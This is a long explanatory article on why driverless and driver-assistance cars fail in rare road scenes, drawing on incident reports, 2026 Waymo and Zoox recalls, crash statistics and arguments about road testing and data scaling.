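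Honda's *Road Departure Mitigation System Limitations* warns that the system may fail to detect lane markings, the edge of the pavement or an oncoming vehicle when "the vehicle is approaching the crest of a hill". Hyundai's *Before using driver assistance system* warns that on hills the car may detect vehicles in adjacent lanes or miss vehicles ahead. The *Limitations* page in the documentation for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, lists "Driving on hills, narrow, or winding roads" as a limitation of both steering and cruise control.

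The examples in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, which covers Tesla's more advanced software, include narrow roads, debris and construction zones, but not hills. Tesla says the list covers only a fraction of the situations that can cause trouble, so the omission is weak evidence that the software handles hills well. The Dutch-market edition warns that the system may not detect objects because of "camera occlusion, angle, or coverage limitations", which would apply at the crest of a hill.

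The manuals add to the owners' complaints by confirming that several manufacturers regard hills as a difficulty. They do not show how often the systems fail there. The same lists include rain, shadows, low sun, tunnels and towing a trailer, and manufacturers have a legal incentive to list every possible difficulty.

### Needless stops by driverless cars

On 1 November 2026, the website Attack of the Fanboy described the first Waymo ride of Lou Pizzichillo, a pastor in Atlanta, who filmed it. While leaving a parking lot, the car stopped at a height bar with a row of hanging chains. It then began a three-point turn but stopped partway through, sideways across a two-lane road, while other cars drove around it.

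A Waymo representative spoke to Pizzichillo through the car's speakers and tried to get the car to detect that it had a way out, but failed. The representative told him that the car was "not taking my suggestion" and that another specialist would have to help.

Pizzichillo joked that the chains must have been scary, and they may well explain why the car turned back. Avoiding them could have been correct, since a Waymo carries sensors on its roof and a passenger can't easily judge whether those would clear a height bar. But the chains don't explain well why the car then stopped in the middle of the turn, where the representative believed it could get out. Waymo's records might show whether the car detected an obstacle there, lacked a path that its software rated as safe, or had some other fault. Attack of the Fanboy had only Pizzichillo's posts as a source and could not verify Waymo's side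 of the story.

Waymo cars apparently got stuck repeatedly at the junction of Washington Boulevard and Robertson Boulevard in Culver City, California. Over several days in early 2026, witnesses filmed cars that stopped while trying to turn right, forcing the traffic behind them to change lanes. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* relies on interviews with residents and the station's own observations at the junction on 4 March. Waymo had not replied to the station's questions.

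A single stopped car might have a broken sensor, but repeated stops on the same turn suggest a problem with the place or with how the cars' shared map and software handle it. FOX 11 lists the kerb, pedestrian movement, signal timing and a wider software bug as possible causes, and some drivers blamed recent changes to the road. The obvious next step would be to compare the failed turns with successful ones at the same junction. Waymo presumably has records of both, whereas witnesses had a reason to film only the failures.

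### Missed hazards

In January 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove onto light-rail tracks near Central and Southern avenues, with a train not far behind. The passenger jumped out, and the car continued along the tracks near another train. The rail operator, Valley Metro, had northbound and southbound trains exchange passengers and turn back, and said it resolved the situation in under 15 minutes. Its account independently confirms the event, which was also recorded on video.

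The cause is much less certain. Waymo gave no explanation. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, pointed to construction in the area and to the light rail there being less than a year old. SlashGear's *Waymo Car Caught On Video Cruising Down Light Rail Tracks* suggests that the car was relying on outdated map data. That is plausible but would be only part of the explanation, because the car's cameras should have had the tracks in view whatever was on the map.

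In August 2026, a Tesla robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat drove through a row of plastic posts that marked off a kerb extension in Austin. Street View images show the posts in place since at least February 2024, so new construction cannot explain the crash. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* describes the passenger's video, in which the car creeps forward, backs up, creeps forward again and then drives into the posts with a thud.

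TechRadar suspects a mapping problem more than a sensor problem, but notes that Tesla, unlike Waymo, does not use high-definition maps, so the onboard computer makes most of the decision. The car's hesitation in the video suggests it had detected something in its way. If so, the software may have classified the posts as harmless or found no better path. A remote operator might also have approved the manoeuvre, but TechRadar could not establish whether one was involved. These would be different failures, and only some would involve misreading the road.

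In August 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco. Paul Harvey, a resident who photographed the car, said it had mistaken the concrete for a road, according to Digital Trends. He may have been right, since wet concrete looks a lot like pavement. But a photograph of the car already stuck can't show whether the software misjudged the surface or missed signs that the road was closed.

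Drivers supervising automated cars usually intervene before it is clear whether the software would have failed. InsideEVs describes a video from August 2026 of a Tesla running FSD Lite, a version of Full Self-Driving for older cars with less computing power. A fallen tree lay in the road at night, and the car did not slow down before its driver braked. Because the driver intervened, nobody knows whether the software would have detected the tree a second later.

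Investigators have examined one older case of a missed hazard far more thoroughly. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a tractor-trailer turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The car struck the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it, killing the driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor Brown had detected the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. Tesla's account describes the reverse of the error on the hypothetical hill, where the software mistakes sky for an obstacle.

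In its 2017 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can only recommend changes, concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention. The board attributed that inattention to overreliance on the automation, and found that Autopilot's design had let him disengage from driving for long periods. Autopilot had been on for more than 37 minutes. By one reconstruction, Brown had about 10 seconds to notice the truck.

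The board also found that the car's systems were not designed to identify a truck crossing its path. This finding weakens the explanation about the bright sky, because the car might have failed to brake for a dark trailer too. It also makes the crash a doubtful example of an out-of-distribution failure, because crossing traffic is an ordinary hazard.

### What a case report can establish

In October 2021, residents of San Francisco's Richmond District complained about a stream of Waymo cars that seemed lost, driving up a dead-end block of 15th Avenue and turning around. The local station KPIX filmed two of them doing it at once. Crowe (2021), in *Why Waymo’s cars keep hitting same SF dead-end street*, quotes a resident who said that up to 50 came on some days, one "literally every five minutes". At that rate, 50 cars would take about four hours, but another resident said that they came at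 all hours.

Waymo replied that its cars were obeying the signs. During the pandemic, the city had restricted through traffic on some streets, including nearby Lake Street, so any car heading north on that block, with or without a human driver, had to make a U-turn to leave. Anyone could check the company's explanation against the signs and barriers on the street.

The explanation accounts for the U-turns, but not for why so many Waymo cars took that street in the first place. Crowe asked what the cars were doing there and had received no answer by the time of publication. The cars also kept their reputation after the explanation was given. In January 2023, SFist (2023) still described a tendency to "do 50-point turns at dead-end streets" as one of Waymo's characteristic problems.

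A video like KPIX's shows the car's movements and part of the scene, but not the route, the map, the sensor data or any instructions from remote staff. A car stopping at a crest could look the same on video whether the cause was a failed sensor, a map error or a correct response to something outside the frame.

A good case report can still establish that a failure happens. The Phoenix video, together with Valley Metro's confirmation, shows that at least one Waymo car has driven onto rail tracks. Engineers can also use repeated reports from one place, as in Culver City, to decide where to look.

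To establish the cause, investigators need to examine the car's logs and, ideally, replay the scene with one thing changed at a time. Outsiders can rarely do this. Even the crash reports that companies must file can be uninformative. Electrek reported in August 2026 that the narrative was redacted in 99.9% of the 3,763 driver-assistance crash reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA since 2019.

Case reports are poor evidence of how often a failure happens, because nobody knows what share of failures becomes public. Suppose 20 videos of a certain kind of needless stop appear while a fleet covers 200 million miles. If people film and post half of all such stops, there were 40, or one every 5 million miles. If they post one in a thousand, there were 20,000, or one every 10,000 miles.

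## What fleet records and recalls show

A company that finds a safety defect in vehicles on American roads must report it to NHTSA and describe the planned fix. A company that owns a robotaxi fleet also has the cars' logs, so its recall reports can include incidents that nobody filmed. The company usually responds by sending new software to the fleet or restricting where the cars may drive, so a recall need not involve taking them to a workshop.

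### The recalls of 2026

Waymo issued at least four recalls in 2026 over scenes that its cars mishandled, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued one. The figures below for the flood recall come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and those for the construction-zone recall come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The rest come from press reports. The source for Zoox is Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, and the main source for the November recalls is Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

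| Recall | Defect | Incidents | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads (May) | On faster roads, the car may slow but not stop for a flooded lane | 1 | 3,791 | Interim limits on where and when the cars drive |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones (June) | The car may enter a zone and drive through it at speed | 13 | 3,871 | New software and operating procedures |
| Zoox, smoke (July) | The car fails to identify smoke | 1 | Over 100 | No details in Engadget's report |
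| Waymo, closed freeway lanes (November) | The car may enter a closed lane and keep driving | 11 | 4,488 | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| Waymo, junctions under manual control (November) | The car may not stay stopped after an officer's signal | 1 collision | 4,488 | New software |

The vehicle count in a robotaxi recall shows how many cars could have made the mistake, not how many are known to have made it. Cars in a fleet share their software, so a defect in it affects all of them, and Waymo's flood and construction-zone filings both put the share of recalled vehicles with the defect at 100%. In the recall of 3,871 cars, the known failures were the 13 incidents that preceded it.

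### Floods, roadworks and smoke

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The software apparently rated the danger high enough to slow down but not to stop, so the fault may lie more in planning than in perception.

Waymo changed its maps and added weather restrictions the same day, to keep the cars off faster roads when and where they were likely to flood. These measures narrow the operational design domain, and the filing describes no change in how the software responds to water. NHTSA replied that the report lacked the required description of a remedy and asked for an amended report. In May, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California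 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. There were therefore probably more incidents than the one in the filing, and the restrictions of 20 April may not have been enough.

The construction-zone recall covers two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars recognize closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off closed lanes.

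That month, passenger Elliot Slade described one such incident in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). He recalled that his car first tried to merge into other lanes on Highway 101, then went through the cones and sped up while a highway patrol car chased it.

In its filing, Waymo gives two possible reasons why its cars entered the zones. The software may have failed to recognise the roadworks, or it may have put too much priority on avoiding some other hazard. In the second case, a car could have detected every cone and still driven between them because the software ranked another danger as worse. Waymo joins the two reasons with "and/or" and does not say how many cars made each mistake. It left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank, both in this filing and in the one about flooding.

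The report that NHTSA received on 17 June described the software improvements only in general terms, but an amended version of 2 July is more specific. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car down when it might already be in a roadworks zone. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote assistance could do more to help a car that had entered one. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. Some cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported a wider return at the end of July.

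Zoox issued its recall after a car drove into an active emergency scene. Engadget attributes the problem to a software glitch and says the cars failed to identify smoke. Of these defects, this one sounds most like an out-of-distribution failure, because smoke is rare on roads and has no fixed shape. But Zoox may have trained its software to ignore thin smoke and steam to avoid needless stops. In that case, the car could have failed on a scene that its training covered.

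### The freeway ban in November

Even with the June software, Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the filing that Rivers summarises. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, says that three cars entered an active construction zone on 5 November, on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

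On 6 November, the California Highway Patrol set up a traffic break on Interstate 280, using patrol cars to slow or stop the traffic behind them while officers cleared debris. Potter recounts in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo robotaxi came up to the stopped traffic, edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated. One patrol car swerved into the gap, and the robotaxi returned to its lane. Rivers adds that the robotaxi had briefly driven onto the shoulder. The patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

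A traffic break can also be new to a human driver. Hogan recalls in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first one confused him, but he stayed back because an officer swerving across the road with lights flashing probably didn't want him to pass. He relied on his knowledge of police, which a person can learn outside of driving. Waymo's slower vision-language model is supposed to supply this kind of general knowledge, but a viewer can't tell from a video what the model contributed on I-280.

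Waymo made an update that same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three more cars entered coned-off freeway lanes. The filing counts them separately from the earlier eight, so they are apparently not the three cars near Burlingame.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo's cars from all California freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered roadworks where people were working. The ban became public on 17 November, and Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Hogan dates the national suspension to the following day. Service continued on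 other roads.

Waymo filed both November recalls on the 19th and announced them the next day. It was still working on a fix for the closed-lane defect when Rivers wrote about it on 30 November. The DMV says its ban will remain until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles, among other things.

Waymo told the DMV that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. That is relevant, but the DMV's case is that the problem recurred. The November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the same kind of failure in May, which is strong evidence that the fix did not cover every kind of closure. The fix may still have helped, but nobody outside Waymo knows how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly before or after the update.

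### Stopping and starting again too soon

The second November recall concerns a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to summaries of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

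The car had therefore recognized the officer's signal correctly but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of view. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

An older recall involved the same pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo said it had corrected this with new software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether the correction had failed, because most of the violations had happened after the update. A completed recall remedy is therefore weaker evidence that a problem is solved than it may seem, at least until the cars have encountered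 the same situation many more times.

### Needless braking

Recalls of driverless cars in 2026 mostly concerned hazards the cars missed. The opposite error is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard with nothing in the way. The longest official inquiry into it was NHTSA's four-year investigation of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, which ended in 2026.

The cars may have braked needlessly even though the investigation ended. US law requires a recall only when a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, so a fault can be common without meeting that standard. As with other owners' reports, the number of complaints doesn't show how often the cars braked needlessly.

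Another source of evidence is the workplace-injury reports collected by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, which cover test drivers in self-driving cars. In September 2026, TechCrunch used OSHA data to report that test drivers at Waymo and Zoox had suffered dozens of injuries during 2025, including sprains and whiplash, according to Engadget's summary. Brief, hard braking was the most common cause, and the cars often braked for debris that was not there.

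This is useful because it records needless stops that did not lead to a crash. Crash databases omit cases where a car brakes hard on an empty street and strains somebody's neck. Even so, the stops that injure someone must be a small fraction of all needless stops, since most hard braking hurts nobody.

TechCrunch described the injury data as somewhat incomplete because OSHA's reporting rules are narrow. Engadget gives the injury totals without the number of test drivers or the miles they covered, so its figures can't be used to compare Waymo and Zoox. Sources inside Zoox said that injuries continued during 2026, but little is known about Waymo's more recent testing.

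Some sudden stops did not come from a misread scene. Zoox contractors told TechCrunch that the company's software sometimes shut down, which also made the car stop abruptly. The injuries may also overstate how often the public experiences sudden stops, because companies may test software on their own staff before they would use it to carry passengers.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

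Crash statistics are much more favourable to Waymo than its recalls are. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found that Waymo's robotaxis had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to Engadget. Waymo's own figures show 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and Rivers cites a Waymo figure of 95% for serious crashes.

The institute's figure covers crashes in general, whereas Waymo's cover the small share that do serious harm. A fleet could avoid nearly all severe crashes and still have many minor ones, so 65% and 94% could both be right. Figures for serious crashes depend on far fewer events. If human drivers would have had 50 serious crashes over the same distance and a fleet has 3, that is 94% fewer, but two more crashes would reduce the figure to 90%.

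Both comparisons make sense only as rates, most naturally per mile driven. Engadget's summary does not give the mileage behind either figure or explain how the human benchmark was constructed, and such choices can greatly affect the result. Human drivers often don't report minor collisions, whereas robotaxi companies are under closer scrutiny, which would make the robotaxis look worse than they are. A benchmark that includes drivers on more dangerous roads than the robotaxis use would favor the robotaxis. Waymo says it uses "statistically comparable human benchmarks", but it chose the comparison and has an interest in the outcome. The institute's figure is more persuasive for that reason, though less favorable to the robotaxis.

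A fleet's crash count can rise even as each mile becomes safer, so crashes need to be compared with miles driven. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. The newspaper's analysis of federal data also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

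Waymo's results don't apply to other companies or to freeways. Engadget notes that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so the institute's figure for that year must come mostly from driving on slower streets.

### A low average and a systematic failure

A fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still fail regularly in one kind of scene, because a crash rate averages over every mile and most miles contain nothing unusual. Suppose that over 100 million miles, human drivers have 400 crashes and a robotaxi fleet has 140, or 65% fewer.

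Now suppose that one mile in 100,000 contains a closed lane that the software handles poorly, and that the cars drive into half of these lanes. The fleet would enter 500 closed lanes over the same distance. If one entry in 50 ends in a crash, the total rises by 10 to 150 crashes. The fleet still has 62.5% fewer crashes than human drivers, even though its cars fail half the time at a task most people find easy.

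Crash statistics are less useful in the real case than in the invented example. None of the 11 incidents behind the November recall involved a collision, so they added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. Someone who had only that rate would have no reason to suspect a problem with closed lanes.

Shared software also makes failures cluster. Seven cars drove between cones on a single day in May, and five passed ramp closures on a single day in April. If one car misreads a gap in a row of cones, the next Waymo will probably misread it too. Human drivers make mistakes at roadworks for many reasons, such as drinking or glancing at a phone, so one driver's error is a weaker sign that the next driver will make the same one.

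The risk to a crew working behind the cones comes from the cars entering their site, so a citywide average does not measure it, and the robotaxis' good record elsewhere does not protect them. For this reason, the DMV could reasonably ban Waymo from freeways even if its cars have fewer crashes overall. Whether the ban reduces total harm depends on how safely Waymo's cars drive on freeways compared with the human drivers who replace them, which city crash rates do not show.

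### What the records leave out

A needless stop that ends without a crash, an injury or a complaint may leave no trace in any public record. If the hypothetical car waits at the hill crest for two minutes and then drives on, nobody has to count the stop. Neither the recalls nor the crash rates show how often a single car stops for no reason on a quiet street. Larger failures become known because they block traffic. At least 100 robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China, after what Engadget calls a system malfunction, and many Waymos stalled during San Francisco's December 2025 power cut.

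Near misses are almost as hard to count. The public learned of the traffic break on I-280 because a passenger filmed it and the video drew more than 3.3 million views. When a car edges towards a closed lane and then corrects itself, the mistake is a valuable warning, but only the company may know about it. Waymo's recall filings are more useful than crash data for tracking near misses because they include incidents without a collision, though the company decides which incidents to list as grounds for a recall.

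The records provide the least evidence about what went wrong inside the software. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* cites an interview with The Verge in which Koopman suggests that Waymo has had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to end-to-end AI, which can mishandle familiar objects in unusual contexts. This could explain why cars drove between cones in May, but so could Waymo's alternative explanation, that the software gave too much priority to avoiding something else.

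The timing doesn't settle it either, because Waymo's public freeway service is so recent that there is little record of how its older software handled the same closures. To test Koopman's explanation, engineers would have to replay the logs from those nights and check whether the software had marked the lanes as closed before the cars drove into them.

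## Why road testing misses rare scenes

Developers have traditionally tested their cars by driving until something goes wrong, fixing the fault and driving on. This works well for common failures, because a reasonably long test will include many of them. Most rare failures don't appear during testing, but developers can estimate how many they have missed.

### A test with no failures

Suppose a car makes a certain mistake once every 10 million miles on average, and its developer tests it for a million miles. If the mistake occurs at random at a steady rate of p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without it is e^(−pn). Here pn is 0.1, so the chance that the mistake never appears in the test is e^(−0.1), or about 90%.

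A test without failures still puts an upper limit on how common the mistake can be. By the rule of three, n miles without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. If the rate were 3/n, the chance of driving n miles without a failure would be e^(−3), or about 5%. A million miles without a failure therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below one failure per 333,000 miles, which is 30 times the true rate in this example.

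In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

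To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% with 95% confidence, a company would need to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which means driving 8.8 billion miles. A fleet that drives 22 million miles a year would need about 400 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

The problem is much smaller for injuries, which were about 70 times as frequent as deaths. A few million miles without an injury would be enough to support the first kind of claim.

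The reasoning was not new in 2016. In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) complained that RAND's researchers had overlooked two predecessors in aerospace from almost 25 years earlier, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. Koopman (2025), replying in the same thread, called the RAND paper dated and listed problems with relying on such calculations, including that every software update could invalidate the miles driven before it. The formula assumes a fixed failure rate, but a robotaxi company may change its software many times during 275 million miles.

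### Repairing one kind of failure at a time

The long tail makes road testing harder because a developer has to find many rare failures instead of one. If a car has 1,000 kinds of failure and each occurs once in 10 million miles, the car will fail once every 10,000 miles on average.

If a car fails in 1,000 kinds of rare scene, and each kind appears at random on average once every 10 million miles, the car fails about once every 10,000 miles. The developer then drives 10 million miles and successfully repairs each kind of failure the first time it appears. Each kind has a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of not appearing during those miles. The developer therefore repairs about 632 kinds and misses 368, so the car now fails about once every 27,000 miles, which makes it only 2.7 times as reliable as before.

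Further driving helps. If every repair worked and caused no new fault, about 10 kinds would be left after 46 million miles in total, and the car would fail once per million miles. If each repair had a 50% chance of working, 61% of the kinds would remain after the first 10 million miles, and the car would fail once every 16,000 miles.

Repairs sometimes fail, as Waymo's school-bus update apparently did. Koopman suspects that end-to-end training is partly to blame, because it can be hard to work out which additional data will correct an unwanted behavior, but he calls this speculation.

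*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that if the distribution of surprises has a heavy enough tail, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe.

### What today's mileage changes

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data page. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the total grows by about 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, a failure that occurs on average once in 10 million miles should appear about five times a quarter, and the chance that it doesn't appear in a given quarter is less than 1%.

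This is a big change from 2016. If a fleet of this size faced only the 1,000 kinds in the example, three months of driving would leave about 7 of them unseen. But most of the failures would now happen in public service, possibly with a passenger on board.

The total is also close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that the federal crash data for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death in a crash involving a Waymo. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the robotaxi, fell, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

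At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance. Even if this death were the only one on Waymo's record, that would not be enough to show that its fleet is safer, because a fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have one death or none about a fifth of the time. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

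The mileage also helps much less if the tail is longer. If the car has 100,000 kinds of failure that each occur once in a billion miles, it again fails once every 10,000 miles. After 271.3 million miles and almost 24,000 successful repairs, 76% of the kinds remain, and the car fails once every 13,000 miles.

Outsiders cannot tell which example is closer to the truth, but a company could get some idea from its own logs. A method developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates how often new kinds of scene will appear by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the miles driven. In the 1,000-kind example, about 368 kinds would appear exactly once in 10 million miles, which gives the correct rate of one new kind per 27,000 miles. Engineers would have to keep counting each kind of scene even after fixing the car's response to it. They would also have to decide which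 scenes count as the same kind, which can change the estimate a lot.

### New cities and new roads

The 271.3 million miles are not all equally informative. About a third were in Phoenix, which is mostly flat, so those miles probably included few steep crests. Only 8.6 million were in Atlanta. If a failure depends on something found only in Atlanta and occurs there once in 10 million miles on average, there is a 42% chance that it has not appeared yet.

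Human drivers' crash rates differ greatly between cities. Waymo's page lists a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Clubic reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, but 4% more in Austin. Austin was a new market for Waymo at the time, so the difference may be chance. Even so, an average from several cities may not apply to each of them.

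When testing moves to a new city, only part of the work has to be repeated. Pedestrians and traffic lights are much the same everywhere, so repairs made in Phoenix should mostly work in Atlanta. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 kinds of rare scene occur in every city and the car already handles them, while the other 200 are local. The car would start in the new city with one failure per 50,000 miles. Only driving there would reveal the local kinds, and after 10 million miles the car would still fail once every 136,000 miles.

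Companies can do some of this driving with a person at the wheel. Waymo plans to open in Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. El Español reports that human drivers map a new city before specialists test the cars there. But this phase usually covers far fewer than 10 million miles.

New types of road have the same effect. The human benchmarks on Waymo's page exclude freeways, and Waymo's experience on city streets did not prevent the failures at freeway roadworks in 2026. The cars had driven little in the places where such failures occur. The failures happened several times within weeks, so they were probably not one-in-a-billion events.

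### Mobileye's argument about scaling

A fleet's recordings also serve as training data. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that more data improves a network in rare scenes too slowly to rely on. If they are right, engineers still have to find and repair each kind of failure. Both run Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance technology to carmakers.

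Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that a network's error often falls in proportion to T^(−α), where T is the amount of data. Reducing the error by a factor of k then takes k^(1/α) times as much data. They say that α is below 0.1 for large language models. Even at α = 0.1, doubling the data reduces the error by only 7%. In a companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they calculate how much data it would take to reduce the error from 10^(−2) to 10^(−6), which they consider the kind of improvement that safe driving needs. At α = 0.1, this 10,000-fold reduction would take 10^40 times as much data.

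One possible explanation for such a small α assumes that rare scenes follow a Zipf distribution. If the scenes are ranked from most to least common, the probability of the scene at rank i is proportional to i^(−β). A smaller β means a heavier tail. The first scene is 100 times as common as the tenth at β = 2, but only about 18 times as common at β = 1.25.

The next step in the derivation is to find how much data a network needs to learn a scene of probability p. The scene appears about pT times in T training examples. Each appearance pushes the relevant part of the network in the same direction, so the useful signal grows in proportion to pT.

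Common scenes add noise, because they often have more than one right answer. A driver might reasonably merge now or wait, but a recording shows only one choice. Even if the network already gives both options the correct odds, each recording pushes it towards whichever option that driver happened to take. These pushes cancel on average but leave a random drift of about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The signal exceeds the drift only when

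T > 1 / (d × p²).

A scene that is ten times rarer therefore needs 100 times as much data.

Once the network has learned every scene more common than scene i, its remaining error ε is the total probability of all the others, which is proportional to i^(1−β). Combining this with the condition on T gives

ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

At β = 1.25, the exponent is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, which leads back to 10^40.

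The result depends heavily on β and on the ambiguity of the common scenes. If each common scene had a single right answer, the network would need to encounter each rare scene only a fixed number of times. T would then be proportional to 1/p instead of 1/p², and the exponent would double.

| β | Exponent | Extra data for 10,000 times less error | Exponent without ambiguity | Extra data without ambiguity |
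|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.10 | 10^40 | 0.20 | 10^20 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 10^24 | 0.33 | 10^12 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10^16 | 0.50 | 10^8 |

Most of these figures are far out of reach, so the argument holds even if 10^40 isn't exactly right. The table also shows how little we can rely on that number.

### How far to trust the assumptions

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not measure β for driving. They show that β = 1.25 would give an exponent of 0.1, as in language models, but the exponent depends on the β chosen, so the match is not independent evidence. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that a related formula fits the behaviour of both human-driven and automated cars. This makes heavy tails in driving more plausible, but the formula describes how drivers behave, not how often each kind of scene occurs.

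The language-model figure is also doubtful. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attribute it to the Chinchilla scaling law, but the 2022 paper that introduced Chinchilla fitted an exponent of about 0.28 for data, after subtracting a minimum loss that no amount of data would remove. With that exponent, a 10,000-fold reduction would still take an impractical amount of data, about 10^14 times as much. The law also describes a language model's prediction error, which is a different measure from a car's failure rate.

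The proof concerns a small network with one hidden layer that learns from scratch, one example at a time. Ninety percent of its examples are of one ambiguous type, and rare scenes appear only at their natural frequency. Developers often give rare scenes more weight and make smaller updates later in training, which reduces the drift. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that large networks would do even worse.

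They also have a commercial interest, since they present the argument alongside Meteor, Mobileye's own tool for finding failures. They concede that general pretraining, simulation and searching fleet recordings for rare events strengthen the signal. They criticize the strategy of collecting more and more of the same data, but say that end-to-end learning could still work.

Experiments on driving models provide some support for diminishing returns. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that errors in predicted paths closely followed a power law as the data grew, but that driving in a simulator did not keep improving with more data. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found power laws in simulated driving. Its planner had no collisions while reversing after training on 5,000 scenes, but the tests rarely involved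 reversing, so the rule of three applies to that result too.

### Do rare scenes have anything in common?

The most important assumption in Mobileye's proof is that the right answer in each rare scene can be independent of the right answers in the others. If so, learning about a mattress on the road would teach the network nothing about a sofa. People who expect scale to work think a large network learns something more general, such as not to drive into bulky objects.

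Even a little carry-over between repairs makes a big difference. If the original 1,000 kinds of failure come in pairs, and repairing one member of a pair also repairs the other, only 14% of the kinds remain after 10 million miles. The car then fails once every 74,000 miles, compared with once every 27,000 without carry-over. If the kinds come in groups of ten, and one repair fixes the whole group, each group appears about once per million miles, so the test will almost certainly reveal every group.

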